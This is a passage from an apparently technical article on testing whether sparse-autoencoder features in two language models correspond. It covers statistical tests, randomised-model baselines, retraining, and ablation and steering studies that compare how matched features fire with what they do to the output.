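**Matching and scoring.** On the first half of the data, the researcher searches all 16,384 features of B for the best match to each of the two features. On the second half, the researcher computes the correlation for only those two pairs and resamples whole documents to get the intervals. Both intervals lie above 0.71.

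The minimum of 100 documents makes these intervals more reliable. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) tested document resampling on simulated data, using scores that compare whole SAEs. The 95 percent intervals contained the true value 94.5 to 95.5 percent of the time, but much less often in a second simulation where a few rare documents had a large effect on the scores.

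The researcher then shuffles B's documents 999 times within the second half, moving all of B's features together, and records the higher of the two pairs' correlations each time. The highest correlation in any shuffle is 0.05, so both features have a p-value of 0.001. The shuffles keep positions aligned, so position can't explain the matches either. With two pairs, the max-statistic correction is small. A researcher testing all of A's features would use the same 999 shuffles but record the highest of up to 16,384 correlations each time.

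**Randomised models.** Feature 812 would not exist in a randomised copy of A, so the researcher randomises only B. Each of the 39 copies keeps B's trained embeddings, has random weights elsewhere and gets its own SAE. The researcher uses the first half of the documents to find each copy's best match for feature 812, and the second half to score it. The highest of the 39 scores is 0.34, which gives a p-value of 1/40.

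Feature 2040, which had looked like the better match of the two, fails at this step. In 25 of the 39 randomised copies, its match is at least as good as in the trained model, so its p-value is 26/40. Model B has a feature for "however", but its randomised copies do too, so the match is not evidence that training led both models to the same feature.

After a Bonferroni correction for two tests, at least 39 copies are needed for either feature to be able to pass. Forty features would require 799 copies. For a long list of features, it is more practical to randomise both models and compare a summary score, such as the median correlation.

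The **within-token test** subtracts each feature's average activation on each token and correlates the remainders. The correlation for the recipe feature is still 0.74. The feature activates on the same words in both models, such as "cup", and on the same occurrences of those words, the ones in recipes. For the "however" feature, the correlation is close to zero.

Four more SAEs trained on model A contain matches for feature 812, and their average correlation of 0.90 serves as a ceiling. The score of 0.82 in model B is 91 percent of that ceiling, so most of the shortfall from a perfect match could come from SAE training.

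**Retraining.** The researcher trains nine more models in the same way as B, from new random seeds, and trains an SAE on each. Feature 812's best matches have correlations of 0.84, 0.80, 0.82, 0.79, 0.83, 0.81, 0.62, 0.78 and 0.82. The average is well above the minimum, but the model with 0.62 is below it. With eight of nine models passing, the one-sided 95 percent lower limit on the share of such models that would pass is only 57 percent. The model that failed may have no close counterpart to feature 812, or its SAE may have missed it. Training a second SAE on that model would help to tell which.

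The report should give the p-values together with the intervals. The p-value of 0.025 means that randomised models rarely match feature 812 this well, but it would be the same if the correlation were 0.40 instead of 0.82.

Differences between training runs can add more error than the choice of documents. Suvorikova and colleagues compared how much SAEs trained on the same tiny language model from different seeds disagreed on stories about animals and on stories about families. With five SAEs, the standard error of the difference was 0.0038 from variation between seeds and 0.0018 from the choice of documents. Unlimited text would have reduced the combined error by only about a tenth, whereas using 20 SAEs cut the width of the interval by more than half.

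### Smaller budgets, narrower claims

Retraining the models takes the most compute. A researcher who skips it can still claim that these two models share the recipe feature, but not that models trained this way generally have it.

Training more SAEs on model A takes much less compute. Without them, the match for feature 812 is still valid, but a missing match would be hard to interpret because, as Paulo and Belrose found, many features don't recur even among SAEs trained on one model. A researcher who hasn't measured the ceiling should report that the search found no match, not that model B lacks the feature.

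The randomised copies need no language-model training, but each needs an SAE unless the features are neurons. Without these copies, the researcher can claim only that "these features fire together on this text". The correlation within tokens can partly replace them and takes almost no extra computation. It would have rejected the "however" feature here, but it would also have rejected a feature for 100 related words, even though such a feature may reflect real learning.

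Even the shuffles can be skipped for one or two strong matches, since an interval from 0.77 to 0.87 already excludes any plausible chance correlation. They are more useful for weak matches and long lists. Setting a minimum correlation, holding out half the documents and treating documents as the unit require almost no extra computation, so these steps are worth keeping even when computation is limited.

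### What matched features do to the output

Two features can activate together and still affect their models' predictions differently, as the matched Arabic-script features of Bricken and colleagues did. To claim that matched features have the same function, a researcher has to change them and compare the effects.

Suvorikova and colleagues show how activation limits this kind of similarity. They consider two SAEs on the same layer and measure the effect of removing each feature. If the effect is proportional to the feature's activation, and the later layers respond to a given direction in the same way on every token, then

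$$s_{\text{effect}} = \rho\,\cos(\mathbf{e}_1,\mathbf{e}_2) .$$

Here $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two features' activations, which is close to their correlation if both fire rarely. The vectors $\mathbf{e}_1$ and $\mathbf{e}_2$ are the changes in output that each feature produces per unit of activation. If two features have $\rho = 0.9$ and their effects have a cosine of 0.5, then $s_{\text{effect}}$ is 0.45. The size of $s_{\text{effect}}$ cannot exceed $\rho$, so under these assumptions similar activation is necessary but not sufficient for similar effects. The same argument applies to two language models with a common vocabulary, because both sets of effects are changes to the scores of the same tokens.

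*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested matched features directly, although in image models. Li trained SAEs from different seeds on the same layer, paired their features by direction, and removed each feature and its match in turn. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes in output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. In three settings, 12, 41 and 70 percent of the pairs passed. When Li shuffled the partners, none of 1,536 pairs passed in any setting.

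The similarity between two features' activations predicted the outcome for about 98 percent of the pairs. Li added this analysis after seeing the main results, and it probably overstates how well activation similarity predicts effects in general, because Li had already chosen partners whose directions agreed. In one pair, the two features changed the edited layer in nearly the same way but changed the final output in clearly different ways, and this happened again on a new set of images.

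Li's standard is stricter than the one in the invented example. At the edited layer, the relative squared difference between two features' contributions is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between their directions and $r$ the ratio of their activations' overall sizes. Even with the most favourable $r$, the result is at most 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two features with a correlation of 0.82, like feature 812 and its match, would therefore fail at that layer even if they pointed in exactly the same direction. Accounting for half of another feature's variance is enough for a shared description but not for interchangeable effects.

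### Ablation and steering in language models

Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of all universal neurons in their GPT-2 models to zero. This changed the predicted probabilities and increased the prediction error far more than zeroing all the other neurons did. The effect was largest in the first layer. About 5 percent of neurons were universal, so the result suggests that these neurons are unusually important. It also implies that the models could lose about 95 percent of their neurons with little change, a surprising result that needs independent confirmation. A universal neuron could be important without having the same function as its match in another model. To test whether they have the same function, a researcher would have to remove each from its own model and compare the two changes.

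Steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to a model's activations, also shows that a feature can have effects we wouldn't expect from when it fires. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied features they labelled "AI self-disclaimer", which were most active where a chatbot says it has no feelings or opinions. In Gemma-2-2B, steering against one such feature reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97 to 61 percent, but it also raised the share written as "we" from 6 to 100 percent. In Qwen3-1.7B, strengthening a feature with the same label replaced many disclaimers with a contemplative voice, but 84 of 96 answers were heavily repetitive.

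The shared label did not predict either effect, and the effects differed between the two models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not match the two features by activation, so the comparison is only suggestive. They also screened 50 Qwen features and found no other case where steering produced a coherent new voice. They attribute this to Qwen's text already breaking down at the steering strengths that change its voice, so the screen is not evidence that such cases are rare.

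Features that fire reliably in many settings can also have little effect. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features involved in starting a translation, using four combinations of source, target and instruction language. In each of Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, 22 features recurred in all four combinations. They then doubled each feature's activation or set it to zero. Only one feature in each model consistently improved translations when doubled and worsened them when set to zero. The other 21 had small or inconsistent effects, or effects that didn't fit a role in starting translations. They measured recurrence within each model, but a feature that recurs across models could have just as little effect.

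*From Correlation to Cause (2026)* reports a related pattern among ten SAE features that respond to names. Removing a feature tended to have less effect the more selectively it responded to one name, with a correlation of −0.56. With only ten features, the two-sided p-value is about 0.09, so the result is weak evidence of a trend.

An ablation that changes nothing doesn't prove that a feature is unused. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, other parts of a network can compensate for the missing one. SAE features often have near-copies, so removing a feature together with its near-copies may reveal an effect that removing it alone does not.

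### SAEs that transfer after a rotation

*Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026), a LessWrong post, tested whether an SAE trained on one model works on another, using nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. In most layers, the SAE's reconstruction of another copy's activations was worse than predicting their average. McCann then fitted a rotation that brought the two models' activations as close together as possible. After the rotation, the SAE reproduced between 85 and 99 percent of the variance.

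The initial failure is expected because two separately trained models are unlikely to use the same coordinates. Best-match correlations avoid this problem because each model has its own SAE and the researcher compares only the feature activations. The recovery also doesn't establish that the models share features, since good reconstruction is possible without them. In a smaller model that McCann studied, the SAE reproduced 94 to 98 percent of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations.

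Correlations between individual features are more informative. In the accompanying preprint, *Polymorphism Is Rotation (2026)*, McCann ran two models' activations through the same SAE and correlated each feature's activations in one model with its activations in the other. The average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. Even after the rotation, much of each feature's activation pattern did not carry over.

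Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the main claim that the models' coordinates differ by a completely random rotation. When McCann trained a separate SAE on each copy, the directions of matched features had an average cosine above 0.9. Under a random rotation, the closest of 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.16. SAEs that started from the same random weights and stayed close to them could produce the high cosines, so a replication should give each SAE its own seed.

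McCann also found that steering directions from one Pythia model had abnormally strong effects in another. McCann predicts that rotating the directions first would help, but had not tested this when writing the post. The experiments are evidence about how models arrange their activations, but do not yet show that matched features serve the same function.

### The case for claiming only similar activation

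Similar activation is a legitimate finding on its own if researchers claim no more than that. Suvorikova and colleagues take a similar position. They define correspondence relative to a chosen measure and a chosen kind of text, and they state that correspondence alone does not establish equal effects on the output.

For some purposes, only a feature's activations matter. Someone who wants to detect when model B is processing a recipe needs a feature that fires at the right time, whatever later layers do with it. A match much closer than in randomised models is also informative in itself, because it shows that training led two networks to distinguish the same thing.

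The phrase "the same feature" suggests more than this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes errors of estimation from a mismatch between the measured quantity and the claim. Baselines such as randomised networks address much of that mismatch, but a baseline for activations doesn't measure effects on the output. For feature 812, the evidence would justify saying that model B has a feature that fires on much the same recipe text. The researcher would have to remove or strengthen the feature in both models before claiming that doing so changes them in the same way.
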